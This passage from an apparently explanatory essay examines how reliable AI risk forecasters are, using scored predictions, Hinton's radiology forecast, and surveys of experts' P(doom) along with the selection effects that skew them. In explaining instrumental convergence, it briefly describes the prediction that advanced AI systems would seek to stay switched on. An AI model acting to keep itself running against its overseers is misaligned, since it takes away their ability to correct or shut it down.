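| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

They did very well on these two tests but underestimated progress on a third, in cybersecurity. On revenue and public opinion, they were wrong by a factor of two or three. OpenAI also rates the risk that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The forecasters gave only a 30% chance that it would raise this rating from medium to high, and it did. Even this rating is about what the models can do, so it doesn't show whether anyone has used one to make a weapon.

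For AI to cause a disaster of this kind, a model has to be capable of helping, someone has to use it that way, and the defences have to fail. Suppose that two forecasters both give a 90% chance that the models will be capable enough by 2030. One gives a 50% chance to each of the other two steps, and the other gives 10%. Their estimates of disaster are:

$$0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \approx 23\% \qquad 0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \approx 0.9\%$$

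Forecasters could get identical scores for predicting what AI can do and still disagree by a factor of 25 about the danger. Training language models for a living helps mainly with predicting what AI can do. The atomic scientists had the same trouble. They predicted that there would be no defence against atomic weapons much better than they predicted the politics.

Geoffrey Hinton made this kind of mistake in 2016, when he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Software has since become very good at many specific image-reading tasks, but hospitals still need radiologists. American training programmes offered a record number of places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and the Mayo Clinic had 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke.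 Hinton told The New York Times that year that he had been talking only about reading images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Hinton was wrong partly about the technology and partly about the job, even though forecasting the future of one profession is much simpler than forecasting the future of humanity. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, decide which scans to order, and carry out procedures. And when scans can be read faster, hospitals may order more of them. A hospital administrator who knew nothing about neural networks might have seen this more easily than Hinton did.

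Hardly any forecasts of serious harm from AI have been scored. *2025 in AI predictions* includes one person's expectation that an incident that year would kill hundreds of people or cause billions of dollars in damage, and judges it probably false. One such forecast shows very little about the people who make them. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that too few forecasts in the field have resolved to judge how reliable its forecasters are, even on when human-level AI will arrive. They add that people with similar training at the same organisation, looking at the same data, often disagree widely about timing and risk.

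No dataset compares how accurately insider defectors and outside critics have predicted harm from AI. No one has yet scored Kokotajlo's, Hinton's or LeCun's views on the chance of catastrophe.

### Who becomes an AI expert

Even a fair comparison of these groups would have to account for people choosing which one to join. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those least concerned about catastrophe were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. Across the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of *instrumental convergence*, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on.

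Field asked people how much they agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. Industry staff, who are presumably closest to the products, were the least worried, though the sample included fewer than 20 of them.

Studying AI safety might make people worried, or people who are already worried might choose to study it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI researchers think the danger is great, and that studying safety changes nobody's mind. If 50 of those 100 take up safety research, along with 18 of the other 900, then the choice of field alone would lead a survey to find that 74% of safety researchers are worried, compared with 5% of everyone else.

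Field's figures can't separate these explanations, and his sample has a selection problem. Only about 10% of the people he wrote to answered, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme that he also belonged to. Respondents who were more concerned were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning, so each side could argue that the other hadn't read enough of the relevant work.

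The experts in the 2022 tournament had selected themselves too. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement unusually concerned with extinction risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Commenters on the tournament's announcement also cited dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been those who thought extinction risk was most worth debating, which could explain part of the gap between the experts' 6% and the superforecasters' 1%.

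Resignations also affect whose views a survey captures. When worried employees leave an AI company, the average worry among those who remain goes down, although the technology hasn't changed. A survey of current staff would then make the technology seem safer, and a survey of former staff would make it seem more dangerous. Researchers could avoid this by recording employees' estimates of the danger on their first day and again every year, including after they leave. That would show whether people become alarmed by what they see inside or were already alarmed when they arrived.
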